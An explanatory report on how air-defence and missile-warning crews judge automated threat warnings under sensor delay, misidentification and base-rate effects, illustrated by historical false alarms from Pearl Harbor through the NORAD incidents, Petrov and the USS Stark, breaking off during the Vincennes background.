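# Human decisions on automated threat warnings when sensor data are late, degraded or misread

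## How a threat warning reaches an operator, and how it goes wrong

Air-defence crews and missile-warning officers watch for attacks through networks of radars, satellites and computers. The equipment detects objects, sorts the detections into a picture of the sky and marks possible threats. A person then decides whether to shoot, warn others or do nothing. That person rarely sees the aircraft or missile itself and relies instead on a console symbol with a number and a label. The system builds this display from measurements of different ages and quality, any of which may be late, missing or attached to the wrong object.

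The decision can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning of a threat that is not there, and a crew that acts on one may destroy an airliner, as the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes did in 1988 with Iran Air Flight 655 and the 290 people on board. A mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces is called friendly fire. A miss is a real threat that nobody warns of or nobody acts on. A crew can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but it needs better information or more time to reduce both.

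### From radar echo to spoken report

*Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) divides a warship's defences into components that detect, control and engage. The detecting components find and track objects, the controlling components identify them and decide whether to fire, and the engaging components carry out the attack. The first two produce the threat warning. A jet flying at 450 knots straight towards a warship will be overhead eight minutes after it enters radar coverage 60 nautical miles away.

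The radar sends out pulses and detects their echoes. Waves, rain, birds and receiver noise also produce signals, so the designers set a level above which a signal counts as a detection. At a lower level, the radar picks up fainter aircraft but also more clutter. The first trade-off between misses and false alarms therefore happens in the equipment, before an operator sees anything.

Successive detections form a track, the system's running record of one object, which gives its track number, position, speed, height and identity label. Each track should correspond to one physical object, as Bath puts it, but some do not. A computer smooths the measurements to make the track. Heavy smoothing reduces noise and makes long-range predictions steadier, but the track responds slowly when the aircraft turns. With light smoothing, the track follows the turn but jitters. Most combat systems filter the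 same measurements differently for different purposes. A heavily smoothed track can lag behind a manoeuvring jet even if every measurement arrives without delay.

Correlation is the step in which a system determines whether two detections or reports belong to the same object. The ship's radar, another ship's radar and a patrol aircraft may all have reported the jet. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), a US inter-service document on how to measure the quality of an air picture, defines the main failures. Tracks are ambiguous when an object has several that the system has not matched to each other, and a track is spurious when it corresponds to no object. If a console shows 12 tracks for 10 real aircraft, the ambiguity score is 1.2, and the operator has to work out which tracks are duplicates.

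The system links information about an object to its track number. If the system drops the jet and picks it up again under a new number, what the crew had learned about it may not carry over. Two aircraft flying close together can also swap numbers and identities, and the task force treats positional accuracy as the central factor in whether they do.

The crew cannot tell from any of this whose jet it is, so they use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly or civil aircraft's transponder answers with a code. According to the US Navy training text *Identification Equipment*, the ship transmits towards the aircraft, the transponder replies, and the reply puts a coded symbol on the radar scope. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not prove that it is hostile, since the transponder may be off, broken or set to the wrong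 code.

Armed forces plan for such silences. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual for all four US services, called the encrypted Mode 4 the primary means of identifying friendly platforms. It listed steps commanders might take when Mode 4 did not work normally, including new identification rules and heavier use of data links. The successor, Mode 5, has a "Lethal Interrogation" format. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), describes it as a last query before weapons release that can draw a reply even from a transponder in standby. This removes one cause of silence for military aircraft but does not help airliners, because Mode 5 is for military use only.

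Intelligence reports can also help identify an aircraft. Bath notes that a report may give early notice of an aircraft and even name its type, but without a precise or recent position. Radar supplies that position, often with nothing to identify the object, so a person or a system has to match the report to the radar track. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) considers a match that is correct at first but fails later, when an adversary's track and a civilian's track cross and nobody can tell which is which after they separate. In Farrell's design, the software attaches both possible identities to both tracks until new evidence arrives. If that evidence shows that one aircraft is civilian, the software infers that the other is the adversary. This saves time, but it depends on both original labels being correct and no third aircraft having joined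 the pair.

The ship may also receive the jet's track over a data link, a radio network such as Link 16 on which ships, aircraft and batteries share tracks. Links deliver data with different delays, biases and gaps, and each source reports its accuracy in its own way. Biases are easy to underestimate. If a ship's north reference is off by one degree, every position it reports for an aircraft 100 km away will be off by about 1.7 km, and averaging the reports won't remove the error. The tolerable delay varies widely with the use. For weapons control, the National Academies give delivery deadlines that range from milliseconds for shooting down incoming missiles to tens of seconds for following a slow target.

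Next comes the label: friendly, neutral, unknown, hostile or some shade between. *JP 3-01*, the US joint doctrine on air and missile threats, in the edition before April 2023, separates positive from procedural identification. Positive identification rests on physical evidence such as an IFF reply, a visual sighting or the radar signature. Procedural identification rests on behaviour. An aircraft that keeps to the agreed routes, heights and times counts as friendly, and one that does not may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. A lost airliner or a damaged friendly aircraft on the wrong heading fits the second description very well. (The doctrine has since changed little on the definition at issue: the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records one altered verb in the definition of combat identification.)

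Some systems assign the label automatically. The doctrine says this saves work and time in a crowded sky, but lists the risks as friendly fire, attacks on civilians and "inadvertent protection for the enemy". Wrong labels can therefore cause missed threats, when an enemy is labelled "friendly", as well as false alarms. Extending one aircraft's label to others flying in formation with it carries the same risks. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force scores the completeness and correctness of labels separately, so a picture in which every track has a label can score 100% on completeness and still score poorly on correctness.

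Software that merges identity evidence can produce a level of confidence that none of its sources gave. Farrell illustrates this with a known puzzle. One doctor gives a 99% probability that a patient's headache is due to migraine and 1% that it is due to stroke. Another gives 99% to allergies and 1% to stroke. The standard methods multiply the two opinions. Stroke is the only diagnosis to which both doctors gave any probability, so it is the only one with a product above zero, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Rescaling the results to total one then raises stroke to 100%. Farrell's preferred method does not rescale, and assigns the remaining 99.99% to the possibility that the answer is something neither doctor listed. If the three options were "fighter", "airliner" and "drone", with "drone" in place of stroke, the display under the standard methods would read "drone". Much of the error, though, comes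 from each doctor giving zero probability to the other's favoured diagnosis. If each had allowed it 1%, the standard calculation would put stroke at about 0.5%.

Later stages rely on the classification made earlier. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) describes a ground-based system in which the software that ranks threats receives only tracks that an earlier stage has classified as hostile or unknown. The software treats all of them as threats and works out how dangerous each aircraft is, but does not assess whether it is an enemy.

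The operator then has to find the result. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher counted more than 20 consoles and up to eight interface formats in a typical US warship's combat information centre around 2002, with critical data written by hand on whiteboards and notepads. Officers who commented on the paper's proposed display asked for a history of track numbers, since one aircraft can have several. Further up the chain of command, theatre commanders use an older shared picture, which is near real time "at best", according to *JP 3-01*.

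Often the person who decides is not at the console and is told about the threat by voice. Roux and van Vuuren observe that information is more likely to be distorted with each point it passes through. They add that someone who watches a situation directly gets an intuitive feel for how uncertain it is, which second-hand reports usually lose. For example, "unknown, possibly descending" can become "descending" in one relay, and the listener has no way of knowing what was left out.

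### Old positions and short flights

Latency is the time between a sensor's measurement and the moment a person sees the result. A jet flying at 450 knots covers about 231 m every second, so a position 10 seconds old is about 2.3 km wrong. A surveillance radar that turns once every ten seconds can cause that much delay by itself, before computers, data links and spoken reports add more.

An error of this size can make the software correlate a report with the wrong aircraft. Suppose a second aircraft follows the jet 3 km behind on the same course, and a report on the jet arrives ten seconds late. If the software compares the report with where both aircraft are now, the reported position is 2.3 km behind the jet but only 0.7 km ahead of the second aircraft. A rule that matches each report to the nearest track would assign the jet's data, including its identity, to the second aircraft.

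If the software has the report's age, it can project the position forward. This works well for steady flight. But if the jet began a 1 g turn at the moment of the measurement, a straight-line projection is almost 0.5 km off after 10 seconds and about 1.9 km off after 20. Projection assumes that the aircraft's motion hasn't changed, and a change may be what the crew needs to know about.

Stale data is information that people or displays still present as current after the situation has changed. Data can go stale even without a network delay. For example, a whiteboard note that a jet is climbing is accurate when someone writes it but goes stale when the jet levels off.

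Delay also reduces the time for checking. If the crew must decide before the jet comes within 20 nautical miles, they have five minutes and twenty seconds instead of eight minutes. Crews facing missiles have less time. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, divides a Patriot battery's engagement into about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify the launch, the predicted impact point and the identity, and 20 seconds to choose a launcher and load data into the interceptor. The total is 50 to 100 seconds. Bertuccelli gave the Iraqi Al Samoud missile a flight time of three to four minutes. A three-minute flight leaves 80 to 130 seconds, and the interceptor needs part of that to reach its target.

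The crew is responsible for only the middle step. If a call to a neighbouring battery takes 20 seconds, the crew has time for three calls when that step is at its longest. Ten seconds of latency takes away half the time needed for one call, and a crew that does not know about the latency will plan as if it still had those ten seconds.

### When to act

Signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions under noise, sorts the results into four types. If the threat is real, the result is a hit when the crew acts, whether or not the weapon strikes anything, and a miss when they don't. If the object is harmless, acting against it is a false alarm and not acting is a correct rejection.

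Let p be the probability that the threat is real, given everything the crew knows. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and count hits and correct rejections as free. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Not acting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

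p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of a real threat above which an operator acts. The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

According to Bertuccelli's slides, thousands of people may die if a Patriot crew lets a missile through, while fewer than ten die if it shoots down a friendly aircraft. With 1,000 and 10 deaths, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%. Bertuccelli wondered why crews who knew that their radar showed false targets still left the system in automatic mode. On these figures, the rule gives them a reason to do so. If the doubtful track could be an airliner with 300 people aboard, the threshold rises to 23% against the same 1,000 deaths.

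Commanders move the threshold in practice, even without a written formula. *JP 3-01* says that in a mass raid, perhaps with weapons of mass destruction, it may be necessary to accept weaker identification and more friendly fire so that no "leaker" gets through. C-UAS Hub's *Real-Time Threat Assessment with Imperfect Sensor Data* summarises a Naval Postgraduate School thesis in which Fredrick Stanford designed a policy that raises an alarm when the probability of attack passes a threshold specific to each location.

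The simple rule assumes that acting always stops a real threat. If the weapon stops only a fraction k of real threats, acting on one saves k × C_miss on average, and the threshold becomes C_FA / (C_FA + k × C_miss). The threshold rises as k falls, so a crew with a less effective weapon should be surer that the threat is real before it fires.

A larger omission is that the rule compares acting only with never acting, when a crew can usually wait. As a target approaches, more measurements come in, and both its position and its identity become more certain. But waiting also leaves fewer chances to stop it. In Bath's simplified model of layered defence, if each of three independent layers stops a target with probability 0.7, a real attacker gets through all three with probability 0.027. That probability rises to 0.09 with two layers left and 0.3 with one.

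Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 9. A crew puts the probability of attack at 20%, twice the 10% threshold for firing. If it fires at once, the expected loss is 0.85, made up of 0.80 for a possible innocent target and 0.05 for a possible leak. If it gives up the outer layer to make a check that settles the question, and fires only on a real threat, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.09 × 9, or 0.16, where 0.09 is the chance that a real threat gets through the remaining layers. At a 90% probability of attack, firing at once is better, with an expected loss of 0.32 against 0.73 for waiting. The two options break even at about 64%. Between 10% and 64%, firing at once is better than doing nothing, but waiting for the check is better still. Real checks seldom settle the question completely, which reduces the benefit of waiting, and a check has no benefit if its result would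 not change what the crew does.

### Rare attacks and second alarms

All of this assumes that p is known, but people tend to misjudge it badly. The reliability of an alarm depends partly on the base rate, which is how common real threats are among all the objects or periods observed. A warning system that detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in only 1% of quiet periods therefore doesn't necessarily produce alarms that are 99% reliable.

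Suppose a real attack occurs in 1 of 10,000 watch periods. Over 10,000 periods the system will raise, on average, 0.99 alarms for the one attack and about 100 false alarms (1% of 9,999). The probability that a given alarm is real is therefore 0.99/100.98, or just under 1%. Given the losses Bertuccelli assumes, this is almost exactly the threshold for firing. A crew that fired on every alarm would shoot at about 100 harmless targets for each real attack. At ten deaths per harmless target, it would kill about as many people as it saved.

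The same alarm is more likely to be real in a war, because attacks are more frequent. If one period in 100 contains an attack, half of the alarms are real, even with the same sensor. Crews are therefore right to consider the political situation, but if they mistakenly believe that war has begun, a worthless alarm will look convincing.

A second independent alarm can greatly raise the estimated probability of an attack. Before any alarm, the odds of an attack are 1 to 9,999. Each independent alarm is 99 times as likely in an attack as in a quiet period (0.99 divided by 0.01), so it multiplies the odds by 99. One alarm raises the odds to 1 to 101, a probability of about 1%. Two raise them to about 0.98 to 1, a probability of 49.5%, and three raise the probability to roughly 99%.

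This holds only if the confirmation is independent, meaning it comes from a second source that does not share the first one's sensor, software or data. In the table, the second source's detection rate stays at 99%, while the rate at which it repeats the first one's mistakes varies.

| Chance that the second source also alarms when the first alarm is false | Probability of a real attack after both alarms |
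|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 49.5% |
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 1.9% |
| 100% (same error repeated) | about 1% |

Most of the benefit is gone by the second row. Two sources that share one false alarm in ten may seem fairly separate, but the probability that their warning is correct is only 9%, where the crew might have assumed 50%. Shared error is hard to notice from a console. Two ships may display the same hostile track because both detected the aircraft, or because one received the track from the other over the link. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force met a similar problem in its own scoring and saw a need to discount certain tracks held in common so that duplicates would not count as new information.

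### The operator and the automation

Many of these systems use supervisory control, in which the machine does the task and a person watches and may intervene. A Patriot battery needs its crew's consent to engage a target in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it engages without waiting for them.

The arrangement depends on how far the operator trusts the machine, and operators can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. People may follow wrong advice or miss something because the system did not flag it, and laboratory studies have measured both errors. Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting automated output that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. Either fault can lead to a mistaken attack or a missed one, depending on whether the machine's output was "hostile" or "friendly".

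An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to sort, fuse or summarise data, or to recommend actions, for a person who makes the decision. With such a system, as with an older console, the operator's agreement counts as a second alarm only if it is based on information the software did not supply. If an operator calls a track hostile only because it is marked hostile on the screen, that agreement does not change the probability that the track is hostile.

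## Radar and missile warning, 1941 to 1995

On 7 December 1941 a US Army radar on Oahu, Hawaii, detected the Japanese aircraft that were about to attack Pearl Harbor. The radar crew reported the aircraft, but the officer who took the call told them not to worry. The best-known warning failures of the next half century were false alarms. US and Soviet missile-warning systems reported nuclear attacks that did not exist, and officers had minutes to decide whether to believe the warnings.

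### Opana, 1941

Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott ran the radar at Opana, near Oahu's northern tip. Their shift ended at seven, but the truck to breakfast was late, so they left the set on to give Elliott some practice. At 7:02 an echo appeared 136 miles out. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army*, Lockard recalled that it was the largest echo he had ever seen and looked so much like the set's main pulse that he suspected a fault. He checked the equipment, found nothing wrong and decided the echo was a flight of aircraft.

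Elliott telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter, which plotted radar reports and was meant to send fighters to intercept intruders. The switchboard operator said nobody was there, then looked and found Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on his second shift. The operator reported back that it was all right. Lockard asked to speak to Tyler and gave him the contact's direction, distance and apparent size.

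In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army*, given within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Tyler said the operator had told him of a large number of aircraft, so that important detail seems to have reached him. He concluded that they were B-17 bombers arriving from the mainland. A friend had told him that an Oahu radio station played music without a break to guide such bombers in, and he had heard it on his drive to work. The contact also lay almost on the line from San Francisco, according to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*.

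A dozen B-17s were on their way that morning, but the first Japanese wave had more than 180 aircraft, and twelve bombers should not have produced the largest echo Lockard had ever seen. Tyler might have discovered the mismatch if he had called to ask how many bombers were due, but he consulted nobody. He had seen the plotting board in use only once, had no controller beside him and told the commission that he had very little idea of his duties. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* quotes his later remark that the centre had "no identification people on staff yet".

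Accounts of when the report was made range from 7:06 to 7:20, perhaps because there were two conversations. The attack began at about 7:50, so the report would have given 30 to 45 minutes of warning. It is less clear how much that could have achieved, because half an hour is enough to man guns, but Tyler agreed when a commission member suggested that nothing was in readiness that morning. Every board of inquiry that heard him cleared him of negligence.

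### Thule, 1960

Ballistic missiles left much less time. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which had a radar at Thule in Greenland, could give about 15 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. On 5 October 1960 the Thule radar reported a massive Soviet attack to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. The warning came with a certainty of 99.9%, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The radar had actually detected the Moon rising over Norway.

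A radar finds an object's distance by timing the echo, and a simple radar treats each echo as a reflection of its latest pulse. The Moon is about 384,000 km away, so its echo takes 2.56 seconds to return. If the radar sends a pulse every 40 milliseconds, it will have sent 64 more by the time the Moon's echo arrives, and the computer will time the echo from the last of them. The Moon will then appear to be less than 6,000 km away, within the range where the radar is meant to detect missiles.

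The 99.9% figure presumably measured how well the echoes fitted the computer's model of a missile attack. Such a figure cannot allow for a cause that the designers overlooked, and it does not take into account how rare attacks are.

The accounts of how NORAD rejected the alarm are second-hand and do not quite match. Time magazine, describing a television re-creation, reported that the screens showed more than a hundred objects but that the computers gave no launch point and predicted no impact points. A better-known story comes from *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, on the popular history site Today I Found Out. In it, the officer in charge, Slemon, asks where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is, learns that he is at the United Nations in New York, and reasons that the Soviets would not attack with him there. Both may have happened. The missing impact points came from the same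 equipment that had raised the alarm, so Khrushchev's whereabouts were more independent evidence, though only of Soviet intentions. NORAD could not check with a satellite, because the United States was still preparing to deploy its infrared warning satellites at the end of the decade.

### NORAD's computers, 1979 and 1980

By 1979, the US could detect a real missile launch in two physically different ways. Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket motor, and minutes later radars would track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how the data travelled. NORAD's computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, and the National Military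 Command Center in the Pentagon. The satellites and the newest radars watching for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four posts. Data from the other radars, including those that tracked intercontinental missiles, reached the other three posts only through NORAD.

Duty officers regularly assessed doubtful signals in a "missile display conference". They could then call a threat assessment conference, with more senior people, and finally a missile attack conference with the president. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine display conferences, almost seven a day, and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. The senators counted four threat assessment conferences, and the officers had never called a missile attack conference.

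On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated mass Soviet attack got into the live system, and NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in an account that Odom (1979) forwarded through the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, but within a minute officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed things that did not fit. The satellites and radars were working normally, yet the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no missiles. The officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* counts eight minutes from when the test data appeared to when NORAD assessed that no attack was under way.

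The check took six minutes, a long time given the threat on the screen. In the late 1960s, US radars could give only three to seven minutes' warning of a launch from a submarine off the coast. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off during the check, without the president aboard. Brown wrote that nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's memo is closer to the event, though he had a reason to reassure the president.

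*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes the failure to testing on live computers and reports that NORAD afterwards set up a separate test site for $16 million. NORAD had earlier asked for an isolated test computer but did not get the money, according to papers in the National Security Archive. Its engineers never reproduced the exact failure. In March 1980 the commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, but he assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent it from happening again.

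The next false warning came from a different part of the system. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which saw none. The SAC controller sent the bomber crews to start their aircraft's engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After a while, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

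The false warnings came from a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so that "000" could become "002" or "200". NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own staff saw nothing wrong.

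Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give three grounds: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real launch would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The second and third grounds depended on the fault producing erratic data. November's false data came from a simulation, and *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a display with all the signatures of an all-out attack. Of the three checks, only confirming that the sensors had detected nothing worked both times.

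Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings appeared again. SAC sent its crews to their bombers a second time. The NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) reports that a smaller incident of the same kind had already occurred on 28 May.

Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that a military assistant, William Odom, woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Odom then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute away from calling the president when he learned from a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates places this in November 1979 and Kimball in June 1980. June seems more likely because the hour matches that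 of the June alarm, and Budura lists sudden displays of 200 and 2,000 missiles. Odom also described the conference call of 3 June as "eerie", according to a later posting by the National Security Archive.

### A Soviet satellite and a Norwegian rocket

The errors in both NORAD cases arose in the computers rather than the sensors, but the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with a sensor error. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* attributes the alarm to a satellite warning system that had just entered service. The system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge the warning, because an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive and Soviet leaders would have needed much of that time to decide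 on a response.

Petrov explained his decision in interviews, including one with the *Washington Post* in 1999 and one with the BBC in 2013. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. The operators watching the satellite's images could not see a missile, and the ground radars had not confirmed one. He also spoke of a gut feeling and put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

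The small number of missiles reported to Petrov was evidence of a false alarm only if the Americans would never open with a small strike, and Soviet planners did fear one aimed at their leadership. In the first minutes, the ground radars would have shown nothing whether or not the attack was real, because they cannot detect a missile below the horizon. Even a missile 1,200 km up, near the top of its flight, is visible only to radars within about 3,600 km, and one launched from the central United States would fly for many minutes before it came that close to a Soviet radar. The lack of radar detections became informative later, and Petrov said he was sure only after some 20 minutes, when nothing had happened.

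Accounts differ on what Petrov told his superiors. In many retellings, he withheld the alarm in defiance of orders. In interviews, he said he telephoned headquarters and reported a false alarm, so he presented his judgement as established fact. In some accounts, the computer had already sent the warning up the chain of command automatically. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several systems. Petrov's report removed one reason to go further, but the record does not show what his superiors would have done without it.

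On 25 January 1995 Russian radars detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. It looked like the start of an American nuclear attack, as Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) describes, and President Boris Yeltsin said that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. A missile from a submarine in those waters could have reached Moscow in roughly ten minutes. Norway had announced the launch weeks before, but the notice had apparently not reached the radar crews, so they had to follow the rocket until its path showed that it was not heading for Russia. It is uncertain how close Russia came to acting. The evidence that Yeltsin activated the command system is largely his own statement, and some specialists doubt that the alert was so serious.

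The Americans had made a similar mistake in March 1980. A Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands included four missile launches, and the projected path of one seemed to reach the United States, which led to one of the four threat assessment conferences. As at Opana, the equipment had detected something real, and the hard part was identifying it.

### Judgement, redundancy or luck

Brown told Carter that the events of November 1979 were on the whole reassuring, because the separate warning paths and the people had caught the error. Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that in June 1980 the electronics had produced false information and "the human part correctly evaluated it". They also defended SAC for starting the bombers' engines. Crews can shut engines down again, and launching nuclear weapons would have required many more steps by senior leaders. In decision-threshold terms,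 a minor, reversible precaution is worth taking at a much lower probability of attack than a nuclear strike is. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, still relies on the senators' findings to argue that the false warnings never came close to causing war.

The opposite view draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means each step sets off the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts and connections.

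In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of US nuclear forces to test the theory that good organisations can run dangerous technology safely through training, backups and learning from error. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He also argued that officials learned less than they should have because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the fault lay in the design of the command system. One of his examples is a November 1979 State Department cable, *Soviets and the False Missile Alert*, meant to reassure NATO allies. The cable stated that fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but Sagan found that no such alert had occurred.

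Several details of the NORAD cases fit Perrow's theory well. The November alarm came from testing, and the June alarms came from messages sent to show that the lines worked, so in both cases a measure meant to make the system more reliable helped cause the failure. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference procedures included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

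The false warnings also led to some learning. In June no fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post taxied into position but stayed on the ground. After June, NORAD changed the test messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings, added error checks and installed a display of its outgoing messages. The fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated at the White House mentions a simpler measure, a secure telephone connection between the command centres so that people could overrule a false computer warning at once. These changes dealt with faults that had already appeared, as did the March safeguards, which had not prevented the chip from causing false warnings.

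The optimists' case is strongest for faults that arise after the sensors have collected their data. In 1979 and 1980, officers could check the warnings from NORAD's computers against satellites and radars that did not share the error, and the check took minutes. The cases of 1960 and 1983 give much less support, because in 1960 there was no second kind of sensor and in 1983 the second kind could not yet have detected an attack. The decision in both cases therefore depended on guesses about the enemy's plans, and such guesses are least reliable in a crisis, when an attack is most plausible.

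The time available limits all of these checks. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when US war plans came to include launching missiles while an attack was still on its way. The earlier safeguard was to wait for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. Odom, who worked in the White House, wrote *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* days after the June alarms. It urged investment in forces and command posts that could survive a large attack, so that the president could respond at a time of his choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

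Neither side can prove much from the outcomes, because only alarms that ended well are available to study. An alarm that started a nuclear war might have left few records and few survivors. Even without that problem, five alarms that ended well (1960, 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995) are weak evidence. If each had carried a 45% chance of disaster, all five would still have ended well about one time in 20. Counting the 147 possible threats of 1979 and 1980 lowers the chance of disaster per alarm that would give the same one-in-20 odds to 2%, but many of those threats were probably too minor to test anyone's judgement.

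NORAD did not log false data from its own computers before June 1980, though its spokesmen guessed that the computers produced such data two or three times a year. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

The missile alarms are also poor evidence of how often officers would fail to recognize a real attack. All five were false, so an officer who dismissed every warning without reading it would have been right each time. Hart and Goldwater noted an air of confusion on 3 June after the command posts had identified the data as false, and asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray data. Before June, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any sign of an attack. Under one of the remedies, he usually had to compare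 NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors first. This spared the crews needless alerts, but in a real attack from nearby submarines it would have used up time that the bombers needed to escape.

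## USS Stark and USS Vincennes, 1987 and 1988

Missile-warning officers in the Cold War could pass a doubtful warning to their superiors, and others had to agree before anyone fired, but a warship's captain may have to decide within minutes and largely alone. During the Iran-Iraq War, two American crews in the Persian Gulf made opposite errors. On 17 May 1987, the frigate USS Stark did not fire on an Iraqi aircraft, which then hit it with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The memory of that error contributed to the second less than 14 months later, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board.

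### The Stark and the rules that followed

During the Iran-Iraq War, Iraq made 153 attacks on merchant ships and Iran made 95 between March 1984 and June 1987, according to *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis on the Vincennes. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an American radar aircraft told the Stark that an Iraqi F-1 fighter was in the air. The Stark's crew tracked it and assumed it was on another mission against Iranian shipping. They radioed the pilot and asked him to identify himself, but he did not answer. He fired two Exocet missiles, and both hit. The Stark never fired, and its Phalanx gun, which can engage incoming missiles automatically, was on standby.

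The crew had grounds for their estimate. Iraqi pilots had flown such missions many times without attacking an American warship, so the base rate of a real threat was low. Shooting down an Iraqi fighter on suspicion would have been a grave step, but readying the Phalanx, like starting SAC's bomber engines in 1980, would have been a precaution that did little harm if no attack came.

Most of what is known about the response to the Stark attack and about the Vincennes comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after the rear admiral who led the inquiry. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that commanders received revised rules of engagement after the attack. The rules stressed that captains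 did not have to wait to be shot at and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. In September 1987, a notice to pilots told aircraft over the Gulf to monitor the distress frequencies and warned that those that failed to answer might be at risk.

A standing operations order, partly dating from September 1986, named suicide attack as the most serious threat and warned that the attacker would probably behave normally until the last moment. Taken literally, this left an airliner almost no way to look innocent, because normal behaviour would not count in its favour. A separate instruction required crews to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

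The attack on the Stark and the new rules lowered captains' decision threshold, because they now considered a missed threat more serious and had clearer authority to act on a suspicion. The default label instead made aircraft seem more likely to be threats before anyone had examined them. After the airliner was destroyed, General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, ordered a correction to the labelling instruction.

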